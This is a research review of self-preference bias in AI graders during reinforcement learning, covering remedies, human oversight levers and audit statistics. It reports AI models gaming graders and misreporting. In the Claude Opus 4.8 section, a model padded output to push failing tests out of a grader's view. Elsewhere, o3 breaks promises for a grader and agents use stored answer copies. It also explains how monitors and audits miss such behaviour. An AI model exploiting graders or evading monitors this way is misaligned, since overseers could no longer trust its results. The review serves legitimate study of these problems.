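### Does self-preference grow from round to round?

Exploitation of AI graders is now well documented, but it doesn't require the grader to favour its own text. Self-preference could also reinforce itself. A model might reward answers that resemble its own, learn to write more of them, and then grade the next round with an even stronger preference for them. Yuan and colleagues hoped instead for a "virtuous circle" in which better answers and better grading support each other, though they expected the gains to level off. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference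 to speed up reward hacking, but left testing this to future work.

An early sign came from a study that involved no training. In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), GPT-4, Gemini and other models repeatedly assessed and revised their own work, including translations. Over ten rounds, GPT-4 and Gemini increasingly overestimated the quality of their translations compared with an automatic measure based on reference translations, mainly because they reported improvements that hadn't occurred. The experiment didn't test whether the models would have been stricter with another model's revisions.

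In theory, a preference for familiar text can grow with each round of training. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme case in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the current model. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each round of training squares these probabilities and rescales them to total 100%. The most likely answer rises to 66% after one round and 87% after two. Accuracy improves quickly if that answer is right, but if the second answer is right, its probability falls from 30% to 24% and then to 11%.

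In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) observed a similar process in training. One method they studied rewards an answer if it matches the policy's most common answer to the same question. The more consistently the policy makes a mistake, the more often this method rewards it. Suppose the policy answers a question eight times, and five answers contain the same mistake, two are correct, and one contains a different mistake. The five matching answers earn 1 and the two correct ones earn 0, so seven of the eight rewards are wrong.

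When Tan and colleagues trained models this way on arithmetic, errors in the rewards accumulated and increasingly favoured wrong answers, and accuracy stopped improving. To find the cause, they added different kinds of errors to correct rewards for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Making the rewards depend on the model's current answers strengthened good updates when its most common answer was right and bad updates when that answer was wrong.

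This experiment comes closest to testing compounding, but the self-reinforcing preference was for the policy's most frequent final answer, not its style or authorship. Rewards from a model judge depended less on the policy's confidence overall, though the dependence could remain strong for wrong answers.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a grader with a favourite animal chose between number lists written by a neutral copy of the same model. Training the copy on these choices shifted its preference towards the grader's favourite animal, and in some cases the shift grew in a second round. But the grader stayed the same throughout, so the copy was repeatedly exposed to a bias that did not itself grow stronger.

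Magistrali and colleagues also amplified the signal by choosing lists according to how much the grader's preference for an animal raised the probability it assigned to them. This removed the ordinary part of the grader's judgement. Kim and Choi calculate that this kind of subtraction would remove at least 96% of the graders' effect in their setup. They kept the ordinary part and still found transfer when the grader was a copy of the policy. With graders from another model family, or with larger models of either family, no individual test met their criterion for transfer. A model that grades itself may therefore pass on hidden preferences that an unrelated grader would not.

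Several training experiments have found no growing bias. *DRT* (2026), a paper on reasoning about images, used Qwen3-235B as the grader. It also had models from two other families grade the policy's answers from the start, middle and end of a 200-update run. The advantages calculated from their grades kept a correlation of about 0.9 with those calculated from Qwen's. That correlation should have fallen if the policy had drifted towards qualities that only Qwen rewarded. However, the graders compared each answer with a reference line of reasoning, which left less room for their own preferences than an open-ended question would.

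*QUBRIC* (2026) trained policies in separate runs with three different graders applying the same rubrics, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the policies to be similar in quality. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) rewarded each answer with a grader's estimate of the probability that it was correct, adjusted beforehand using answers from four other models. A program checked all 25,600 answers in each run, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. This differs sharply from Zhou's result and suggests that inflation depends heavily on how the grader works.

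*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) adjusted an agent's instructions instead of training its model. Scores rose by 0.069 with graders from the same family as those used for the optimization, and by 0.129 with Claude Opus 4.8, an outside grader. If the new instructions had only suited one family's preferences, the outside grader's scores should have risen less. The comparison covered only 12 tasks.

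These studies kept their graders fixed, so they don't show what happens when a grader learns alongside the policy. *J-Zero* (2026) trained both together and found that the grader's accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 92.61% to 93.95%, with the largest gain on chat. *RecurSE* (2026) trained a grader on rewards from an up-to-date copy of itself, which checked its reasoning against higher-level rubrics. The grader improved enough to provide better training data for another model, but the rewards eventually levelled off and the grader got worse at unfamiliar kinds of task.

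A self-driving experiment had a worse outcome. In *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), the system's own critic decided whether to keep each new version of a driving policy. In every run, the critic kept a version that did worse than its predecessor in Boston, a city outside the training data. A separate judge, isolated from training, rejected all 15 new versions it reviewed.

These results show that a grader that learns during reinforcement learning can improve or mislead, but they don't show whether its preference for its own outputs grows. An average accuracy score like J-Zero's can easily miss such a change, because a grader could gain a point on a benchmark while becoming more lenient towards its own mistakes. GPT-5's high accuracy on program tests similarly hid its leniency towards its own failures.

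## What reduces the bias?

Developers can try to reduce a grader's tendency to favour its own text by changing the answers it reads, how it reaches a verdict, or the criteria it applies. They can also choose a different grader or let a program overrule the grader. Each approach has helped in some tests, but the gains are partial, and some disappear when researchers take the method further.

### Disguising the author

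If a grader favours text because it recognizes the wording or finds it easy to predict, rewording the text should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, altered answers before a grader compared them in pairs. Replacing a few words with synonyms reliably reduced self-preference. Changing "quickly" to "swiftly", for instance, keeps the meaning but makes the text a little less typical of its writer.

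However, self-preference rose again when Mahbub and Feng removed more of the stylistic differences between the answers. They suggest that a grader can recognize its own work at many levels of meaning. Even when two answers share a style, the grader may still agree with the opinions in its own answer.

Some of the preference measured in this kind of test may have nothing to do with authorship. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with substitute answers as a control. Llama 4 Scout still favoured its own losing answers by 6 to 8 percentage points, but Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B favoured the substitutes. These two graders had no preference for their own answers that hiding the author could remove, so if they choose those answers less often after rewording, the rewording may simply have made the answers worse.

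Rewording answers before grading takes little compute and needs no access to the grader's internals. In training, though, it would also remove useful information. If another model rewrote every answer in the same style, the policy would no longer be rewarded for phrasing familiar to the grader, but it wouldn't be rewarded for clear prose either.

### Splitting the verdict into five choices

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, changed the question they asked the judge rather than the answers it graded. They first needed a measure of bias that didn't depend on which model wrote better answers. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored them from 0 to 10. They treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

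Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equally good answers in both orders. A model's bias is the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times, minus the share in which it chose a given answer by another model both times. For LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, the shares were 74.1% and 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they were 19.3% and 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points.

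To reduce the bias, the researchers had graders choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most of these criteria won the comparison, so a grader's own answer would lose if it won only on depth and clarity. A familiar layout can easily improve a grader's overall impression of an answer, but it matters less when the grader is judging which answer is more accurate.

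The researchers tried this on four graders with strong self-preference. The reported average reduction in bias was 31.5%, and the graders remained about as good at identifying clearly better answers. Much of that average came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The reduction for the other three was only about 10% or 19%, depending on whether the 31.5% is the fall in average bias or the average of the four reductions. LongCat's remaining bias, about 9 points, was still above the 8-point threshold that Yang and colleagues use to classify a grader as biased.

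It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from splitting the verdict. The paper describes the original method both as a single choice between two answers and as separate scores for each. If the graders originally scored answers separately, the switch to direct comparison could explain part of the improvement.

Asking the grader to explain itself before deciding did not reliably reduce the bias. In Yang and colleagues' test, it sometimes increased the bias slightly. When Roytburg and colleagues had graders reason step by step about mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B still favoured their own losing answers by 18 to 19 points after the study's control, and the 32B version did so by 8 points.

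The five-part verdict takes more computation than a single choice, but it requires only a new prompt. Yang and colleagues caution that they did not separate self-preference from family bias. Their 20 models include several from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Moonshot, so some of the answers compared with the grader's own came from models in the same family.

### Rubrics fitted to expert writing

On September 29, 2026, the Meta researcher Jason Weston announced on X that "we've solved the AI slop problem" (Novaknown, *A Potential Solution to AI Slop*, 2026). "Slop" is a common name for poor AI writing. Li, Jin and colleagues published the full account a month later in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026). They argue that AI graders reward slop, so training a model on those grades makes it produce more.

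To test the graders, Li and colleagues removed one section, such as the introduction, from well-written computer science papers. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each wrote a replacement of similar length. The same two models compared each replacement with the original, in both orders. They chose the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which graded. When the researchers used rubrics written by a model, the AI version scored higher every time.

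Rubrics of this kind tended to list the claims, methods and results that a section should cover. An introduction that summarized the whole paper could meet more criteria than one whose author had deliberately left things out. Li and colleagues therefore used the expert originals to improve the rubrics:

1. A model follows a set of general instructions to write a rubric for each missing section.
2. A grader uses the rubric to score the original and a model's replacement.
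3. Another model, Kimi K2.6, reads the results, including the cases where the replacement won. It revises the general instructions to give the originals a larger lead.
4. The process repeats several times, and the researchers keep the best version of the instructions.

The method needs no new human labels because it assumes the expert's version is better. The first trial used 52 sections from 13 papers, with five papers kept for validation. On those five, the originals started 4.2 points behind the replacements and ended as much as 2.76 points ahead, mostly because the replacements' scores fell. The revised rubrics rewarded economy, careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose.

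Li and colleagues then used such rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO on 2,244 paper sections, with a much larger Qwen model as the grader. After the first round of training, they fitted new rubrics to the faults that remained and trained the model again, using both sets. They kept a third set for testing. GPT-5.6 graded the final comparison, with scores scaled so that the human originals always get 10:

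| Writer | Round 1 rubrics | Round 2 rubrics | Round 3 rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

One round of training raised the score on the rubrics used for training from 8.1 to 11.0, above the human level, but lowered the score on the next set from 10.4 to 7.0. The model had learned to satisfy particular rubrics while getting worse on other qualities. The second round reversed this decline, which is a good reason to renew rubrics during training.

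The table also weakens the claim that the rubrics identify expert writing. Eight of the ten models tested scored above the human originals on the round 2 rubrics. The researchers had fitted those rubrics to the faults of one partly trained model, and other models evidently had different faults.

One round of the method raised Qwen's score for continuing stories from 2.8 to 8.2, but its score for writing Wikipedia sections rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, compared with 8.9 for GPT-5.6. Li and colleagues partly blame the training grader. In a separate test, they found that a weak grader could prefer AI text to human text on both tasks, even with fitted rubrics.

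The human evidence consists of 38 blind judgements by the study's authors, who preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories. They know their own papers well, but they may also share a taste that the rubrics were designed to capture. None of the judgements compared AI writing with the expert originals, so they don't test the assumption that the originals were better. Scores from the fitted rubrics give that assumption some support, because the human lead over GPT-5.6 rose with the papers' rated writing quality, from 0.37 points for low to 0.95 for medium and 1.39 for high.

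The method targets a preference for AI text in general, and its effect on self-preference is less clear. The human originals led by 1.35 points when the model Muse Spark 1.1 graded its own replacements for the held-out papers, and by 1.79 points when GPT-5.6 graded the same replacements. Muse Spark may still have favoured its own text slightly, or the two graders may use the scale differently.

Better criteria help only if the grader applies them. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) found that graders often kept the same verdict when the researchers reversed the answer or the criterion. A simple classifier could partly predict the verdicts from the rubric's text alone.

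### Choosing and updating the grader

A developer can also look for a grader that already has little bias. Yang and colleagues first checked whether their 20 models could identify the better of two clearly unequal answers. Thirteen did so at least 80% of the time, and only three of those had a bias within 8 points of zero: DeepSeek-V3-0324, Grok 4 Fast and Kimi Linear 48B. Scoring the answers for this test cost $77.81, which is cheap enough to repeat.

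The test is worth repeating, because a later DeepSeek model, V3.2, had a bias of 22.6 points. The result also may not carry over to other tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was biased against its own answers in this test, but it was more lenient towards its own failures in Pombal and colleagues' programming test.

Averaging across several graders can reduce bias by cancelling preferences that differ between them, as it did in Kim and Choi's experiment with favourite animals. But averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the graders share, such as those that passed Zhou's three-family panel.

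Since a fixed grader or panel gives the policy a fixed target, some researchers train the grader too. In *RLAC* (2025), a policy writes biographies while a second model, called the critic, looks for mistakes:

1. The critic reads a biography and names one claim that it expects to be wrong.
2. An external validator checks the claim against Wikipedia.
3. If the claim is wrong, the critic earns 1 and the policy earns 0. If it is right, the critic earns 0 and the policy earns 1.
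4. Both models learn from the results through DPO.

The validator decides the outcome, so the critic gets no reward for approving of the policy's prose. This addresses the concern that the critic might prefer the policy's outputs because both start from the same pretrained model. The validator also doesn't need to check every claim if the critic is good at finding faults, because a biography is entirely correct only if its most doubtful claim is correct.

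In eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every claim reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks (438,949 instead of 76,800). Training with a conventional reward model reached 72.3%. The lead of about two points over full checking is less certain than the saving in checks, because the test covered only 50 people and FactScore, which measured the final accuracy, was also the validator during training.

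Many kinds of writing contain few claims that a validator can check. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, trained a critic to help improve such writing rather than catch errors in it. The critic comments on a draft and the policy revises it. The critic's reward is an AI judge's score of whether the comment identified a real weakness, whether the policy acted on it and whether that aspect of the text improved. The policy learns to prefer its successful revisions to its first drafts. The two models take turns training so that the comments remain useful as the policy's abilities change.

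The policy, Qwen3-8B, improved from 72.33 to 76.72 on WritingBench. The trained critic had 8 billion parameters but was more useful than an untrained one with 120 billion. However, AI judges provided both the critic's reward and the benchmark scores. If they favoured the same familiar style, the policy could raise its score by adopting that style. Updating the critic keeps its comments relevant but doesn't remove any bias in the judges.

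Li and colleagues also tried updating rubrics continuously, by training a rubric writer alongside the story writer. The story writer's score rose from 2.8 to 6.0, less than the 8.2 with rubrics fitted beforehand. But the test used those earlier rubrics, which put the continuously updated version at a disadvantage.

### Letting a program overrule the grader

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* argues that an AI grader should advise and fixed rules should determine the final decision. It draws on several months of running systems that automatically rewrite an AI model's instructions, mostly for reviewing contracts. These systems change prompts instead of training a policy, but like reinforcement learning, they keep whatever scores best.

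In one early case, an AI grader rated the quality of code from 1 to 5, and an optimizer rewrote the grader's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. The optimizer replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The grader then returned prose without ratings, and the software entered a 3 for every missing rating without warning. Because 3 was closer to the average reference rating than the grader's previous scores were, the typical error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system chose the placeholder. A rule rejecting replies without ratings would have prevented this.

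In another case, agents found stored copies of the correct answers in their working environment. They passed 100% of the tests, although their true success rate was 68%. A better grader would not have helped, because the answers it received were correct.

The author's later system, PROCTOR, gives different powers to different components:

- One model diagnoses failures, a second proposes changes to the instructions and a third reviews the proposals. None of them can open files or apply a change.
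- Mechanical checks examine each proposal before the reviewer sees it. If a proposal fails them, the reviewer can't approve it.
- A coordinating agent applies approved changes and reverses those that lower the pass rate.
- A set of hidden test cases shows whether the changes also work on examples that the other models haven't seen.
- "Canary" cases are impossible to pass honestly, so a perfect score indicates cheating.

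The system limits errors of judgement but does not eliminate them. The model that proposes changes has a record of why the reviewer rejected its previous attempts, so it may learn to satisfy the reviewer instead of solving the problem. PROCTOR reduces this risk by allowing only three attempts. Six rounds of rewriting the code grader's rubric brought little lasting improvement. The only reliable gain came from fixing the order of the grader's output, which matches Zhou's result with graders that commit to an answer first.

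Fixed rules can be wrong too. One rule in the contract tests accepts an extracted passage only if the words it shares with the reference passage make up at least half of all the words that appear in either one. If the reference has 20 words and a correct extraction contains only the nine that matter, the fraction is 0.45 and the extraction fails. In another test, a corrupted reference label led the optimizer to delete correct compliance rules. People therefore still have to check the labels and thresholds that the program enforces.

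The evidence for this system comes from sets of 9 to 100 cases, usually with one run each, and all the models belonged to one family. Li and colleagues provide better-controlled evidence from training. They turned coding tasks into conversations for training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and used tests to select tasks of suitable difficulty. Training on these tasks raised the model's average score on three coding benchmarks from 21.0 to 34.0. When an AI judge replaced the tests during task selection, the average rose only to 25.0, and the score on one benchmark fell from 36.8 to 28.0.

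Programs can also check some aspects of style. Training on the fitted rubrics had made Qwen's stories less like human prose in some respects. Their average sentence length rose from 13.4 words to 27.1, compared with 17.1 in the human originals. Li and colleagues then multiplied the rubric reward by a second score, from a program that compared features of each story, such as sentence length and punctuation, with those of the human original. The average sentence length fell to 19.7 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

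The forum post *on slop 1* proposes a similar combination. Its author preferred human text to a model's rewrite in 90% of blind comparisons, but an AI grader did so in only 5%, so the author added a program that counts words and statistical patterns typical of slop. The human preferences reflect one person's taste, and a policy could learn to avoid everything the program counts and still write badly.

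### Which remedies researchers have tested in training

The studies that directly measured self-preference used fixed answers. The training experiments instead measured the quality of the policy's answers or how many errors the grader missed. A method can improve both without reducing the grader's preference for its own text.

| Remedy | Tested on | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | Fixed answers | Self-preference |
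| Splitting the verdict into five choices | Fixed answers | Self-preference |
| Panels from several families | Fixed answers and training | Self-preference on fixed answers, wrong answers passed in training |
| Solving the problem independently before grading | Fixed answers and training | Wrong answers passed |
| Rubrics fitted to expert writing | Fixed answers and training | Preference for AI text on fixed answers, writing quality after training |
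| A critic whose claims a validator checks | Training | Factual accuracy and working code |
| A critic that adapts to the policy | Training | Writing quality according to AI judges |
| A program that scores surface style | Training | Similarity to human prose and rubric scores |
| Rules that overrule the grader | Automatic rewriting of prompts | Pass rates and rejected changes |

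## What can people still control from outside the loop?

People who no longer grade answers themselves still choose the grading model and decide what it rewards. During training, they can read samples of answers, watch for warning signs, change the reward or stop the run. They have to make the initial choices, which affect every answer, before they know how the policy will respond. Later corrections depend on someone noticing a problem among far more answers than people can read.

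### The levers

| Lever | What people decide | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Principles and rubrics | What counts as a good answer | The policy meets the written criteria while its answers get worse |
| Choice of grader | Whose mistakes and preferences enter the reward | A grader that is fair on one task favours itself on another |
| Audits | Which verdicts people check for themselves | The sample misses rare errors |
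| Monitoring | Which warning signs to look for | The policy's text shows no sign of the problem |
| Changing or stopping the run | Whether to alter the reward or return to an earlier version | Nobody notices the problem in time |

Of the things people still control, written instructions affect the most labels. In Constitutional AI, 16 principles governed 182,831 comparisons, an average of about 11,400 per principle. The wording of each principle therefore improves or distorts thousands of labels. People who label comparisons one at a time also make mistakes, but their mistakes differ and partly cancel out.

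People can also change the reward, which has large and partly predictable effects. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics to describe how far a behaviour spreads under GRPO. The spread depends on how common the behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how much advantage the reward gives to answers that show it. Suppose 2% of answers flatter the user, and each batch of training multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.01. After 200 batches, 13% of answers will flatter. If a new rubric penalizes flattery so that each batch divides the odds by 1.01, the share will fall from 2% to 0.3% over the same 200 batches.

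The Beam developers fitted the equation's one constant to a single run and found that the equation accurately predicted, across 318 runs, how far a change in the reward would suppress misbehaviour. But the update can only penalize what the policy does, so changing the reward can't suppress a behaviour that never appears during training.

Developers can also remove part of the training. Anthropic dropped some training in business skills and in dealing with adversarial agents before Claude Opus 4.8, because it had contributed to misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.7. In a simulated retail business, Opus 4.8 no longer showed Opus 4.7's bad conduct, but it was less successful.

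Going back to an earlier version of a model works only if someone knows which version was best. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model, for instance, got worse while its grader's scores kept rising, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have kept the last version.

### What a random audit finds

Suppose reviewers check a random sample of n answers and recognize every error they see. If a share p of all answers contains an error, the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

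chance of finding an error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every answer in the sample is free of errors.

| Share of answers with the error | Sample of 100 | Sample of 1,000 | Sample of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Reviewers who read a sample of 100 answers will almost certainly see an error that affects one answer in 20, but about nine times out of ten they will miss an error that affects one in 1,000. For a 95% chance of seeing an error at least once, the sample size must be about 3 divided by the error rate, which is 3,000 answers for an error that affects one in 1,000.

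By the same rule, if an audit finds no errors in 1,000 answers, the true error rate is probably below 0.3%. In a run of nine million answers, a rate of 0.3% would still mean 27,000 errors, any of which training might reinforce. Reviewers also miss some errors, and if they recognize only half of those they read, their chance of finding an error that occurs in 0.1% of answers falls from 63% to 39% in a sample of 1,000.

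A random audit is particularly likely to miss a grader's favouritism towards itself. In Pombal and colleagues' programming test, GPT-5 gave roughly 68,000 verdicts, 128 of which wrongly passed its own programs on tests they had failed. A random sample of 1,000 verdicts would contain about two of these errors, which would look like ordinary mistakes. A sample of just 20 verdicts on tests that GPT-5's own programs had failed would contain seven or eight. An audit for self-preference should therefore concentrate on cases where the grader's own answer, or a related model's, is known to be worse. Auditors need reference labels to find these cases, and they have to suspect the problem before they look for it.

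When people don't know where to look for bad behaviour, they can use a model to select which transcripts to read. Suppose 300 of 300,000 transcripts contain some bad behaviour, and a screening model flags 3,000 transcripts, including 240 of the bad ones. Then 8% of the flagged transcripts are bad, compared with 0.1% overall, so someone who reads 100 flagged transcripts will almost certainly find the behaviour.

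But the other 60 bad transcripts are scattered among 297,000 that nobody plans to read. A random sample of 1,000 of those has only an 18% chance of including at least one. If the 60 have something in common that the screening model can't recognize, reading more flagged transcripts won't help find them.

### What Anthropic found in the training of Claude Opus 4.8

According to the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the model's reinforcement learning. Software running on Claude Opus 4.7 summarized the transcripts and scored each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

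Anthropic found that in about one training episode in 1,000, Opus 4.8 considered how to satisfy a grader in ways that didn't fit the task's purpose. Sometimes it chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. At other times it worked out the scoring formula from a baseline score in the task, or gave an answer that its reasoning had shown to be wrong.

Some of these tasks had no mention of grading. In one, a user asked an early version of the model to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. The model guessed that a grader's clock might show an earlier date and reasoned about what it would do in that case, instead of asking the user about the date.

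Anthropic found no clear cases of such open reasoning in the final model, but its monitoring of internal use turned up very rare attempts to get around AI graders. In one session, an AI grader kept sending Opus 4.8 back because tests were failing. The grader could see only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript. Opus 4.8 opened the grader's script and concluded that the failing tests didn't reflect the quality of its solution. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and generated enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view.

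Anthropic also looked for reasoning about graders that never appeared in the model's text. It recorded the model's internal activations at 50 random tokens in each of tens of thousands of training episodes. A natural language autoencoder translated each set of activations into a short description. A classifier built on Claude then judged whether the description reflected reasoning about a grader, and a second classifier judged whether the model was trying to exploit the grader.

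| What Anthropic detected | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning about satisfying a grader against the purpose of the task | about 0.1% |
| Awareness of a grader in the activations, when neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one | about 5% |
| Attempts to exploit a grader, judged from the activations | 0.5% |

The 5% is not a rate of hidden cheating, because a model can be aware that something will check its work and still do the work properly. The 0.5% is more comparable to the 0.1%, and the difference between those two suggests that reading the model's reasoning misses part of the problem. But the 0.5% includes episodes in which the prompt itself mentioned grading. Anthropic considers many of those harmless and doesn't trust the method to give precise rates. The 5% may also be too low, because 50 tokens are a small part of a long transcript.

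A separate monitor tracked internal features associated with cheating, deception and other problems, and flagged transcripts in which those features were unusually active. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems the monitor revealed, but never used its readings as a reward. A policy rewarded for clean readings could learn to produce them without behaving better, much as Zhou's policy learned to get wrong answers passed.

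Anthropic called the speculation about graders the most concerning trend in Opus 4.8's training, because it may mean that the model prioritizes appearing to succeed over succeeding. It also reported that the trend had not led to more unwanted behaviour. In a test where models summarized flawed coding work, Opus 4.8 failed to mention important problems 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview.

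### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A model may behave well in tests because it does what its developers intended, or because it predicts what the grader will reward and does that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model give the same answers, so an audit of answers can't tell them apart. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

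The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used this procedure:

1. They generate articles, textbooks and other documents in which graders reward one habit and users prefer its opposite. For example, the documents might say that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and that users want ordinary loops.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the model on these documents.
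3. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each one uses list comprehensions.

The "grader gap" is the first copy's rate minus the second copy's. If the first copy uses list comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap. The measure compares two copies because reading many documents about list comprehensions could make any model use them more often.

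Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may not believe the statement or may treat it as a test. The researchers saw GPT-5.5 submit the code that users preferred because it suspected a test.

They applied the method to several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three stylistic habits, the grader gap grew between the early and late versions. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either against a fictional EU law. Training had therefore specifically increased the grader's influence.

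A harder test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task turned out to be impossible without it. According to one set of documents, graders rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. According to the other, graders rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task completed.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
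|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version could be highly honest or highly dishonest, depending on what it believed the grader rewarded. In both cases it mostly went against what the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted. The two versions are not perfectly comparable, because the documents lowered the earlier version's rate of broken promises in both conditions, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty in general. This affects the individual rates more than the gap between them.

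To check the measure, the researchers applied it to models with known habits. A version of GPT-OSS-120B that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to exploit its rewards had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that a similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned the habit only weakly. In an example from the same account, a user asked o3 for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even numbers, and o3 answered 4.

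The o3 result comes from one training run, and the trend varied in strength between evaluations. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project by vigji, reported that the method found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The project tested only one model, which probably had far less reinforcement learning than o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

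### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Developers often respond to a bad habit by adding more kinds of training task, so that the habit no longer earns reward. With reward-seeking, this may backfire. The forum post *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a policy can succeed at a task in two ways. One is a habit that works only on that kind of task and appears in 10% of answers. The other is to work out what the grader rewards, which works on every kind of task but appears in only 0.1% of answers. An approach's weight grows by 1% with each batch on which it succeeds, and training lasts 1,000 batches.

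With one kind of task, the habit and the general approach of working out what the grader rewards grow equally fast, so the habit stays 100 times as common. With ten kinds, each habit is reinforced in only 100 batches, while the general approach is reinforced in all 1,000 and ends up about 77 times as common as any one habit. This calculation assumes that what a policy learns about graders on one kind of task carries over fully to the others. If it doesn't, the general approach loses much of its advantage. In *Physics of RL*, even a very rare tendency to reason about reward can come to dominate if the training is diverse enough.

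Van der Weij and colleagues make such arguments quantitative in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it on several training pipelines. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Measuring the pressures separately should help developers choose a remedy that addresses the cause of an unwanted trait.

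Reward-seeking would also change how the other controls work. Rewriting a rubric would still change the policy's behaviour, perhaps very quickly, but the change might last only as long as the policy expected that rubric to apply. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may just teach a model what graders reward in particular settings. If the grader prefers text like its own, a reward-seeking policy could also learn to supply such text on purpose, even when users want something else. Højmark and colleagues didn't include a grader with that preference in their experiments.

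Tests of finished models have a related weakness, because models can behave differently when they recognize a test. OpenAI notes that this has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Anthropic examined the effect in 200 scenarios by suppressing Opus 4.8's internal representations linked to being tested. Deception, omissions and cooperation with misuse increased moderately. Suppressing unrelated representations had a similar but smaller effect, and the method made the model's output generally worse, so only part of the increase can come from the model no longer recognizing a test.

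### Models that review their relatives

Claude models did most of the review of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 screened Opus 4.8's training transcripts. In the main behavioural audit, Mythos Preview and a variant of Opus 4.7 each investigated Opus 4.8 in about 1,300 scenarios. Mythos Preview also checked 780 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for signs that the model had underperformed on purpose.

One argument for automated review is that people could not do this work. At five minutes each, 300,000 transcripts would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one full-time reader. Anthropic's whole alignment assessment took over a hundred hours of expert time, in which people inspected hundreds or thousands of transcripts. Human verdicts are also imperfect. The labelers for InstructGPT disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons, even on fairly ordinary answers. Raters may be swayed by flattery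 or confident prose, and few can check a long proof or a large codebase.

A model is also much easier to test than a person. Researchers can show it the same transcript with a different author's name, reverse the order of two answers or change one word of its instructions, and repeat this thousands of times. Most of what they know about self-preference comes from such experiments.

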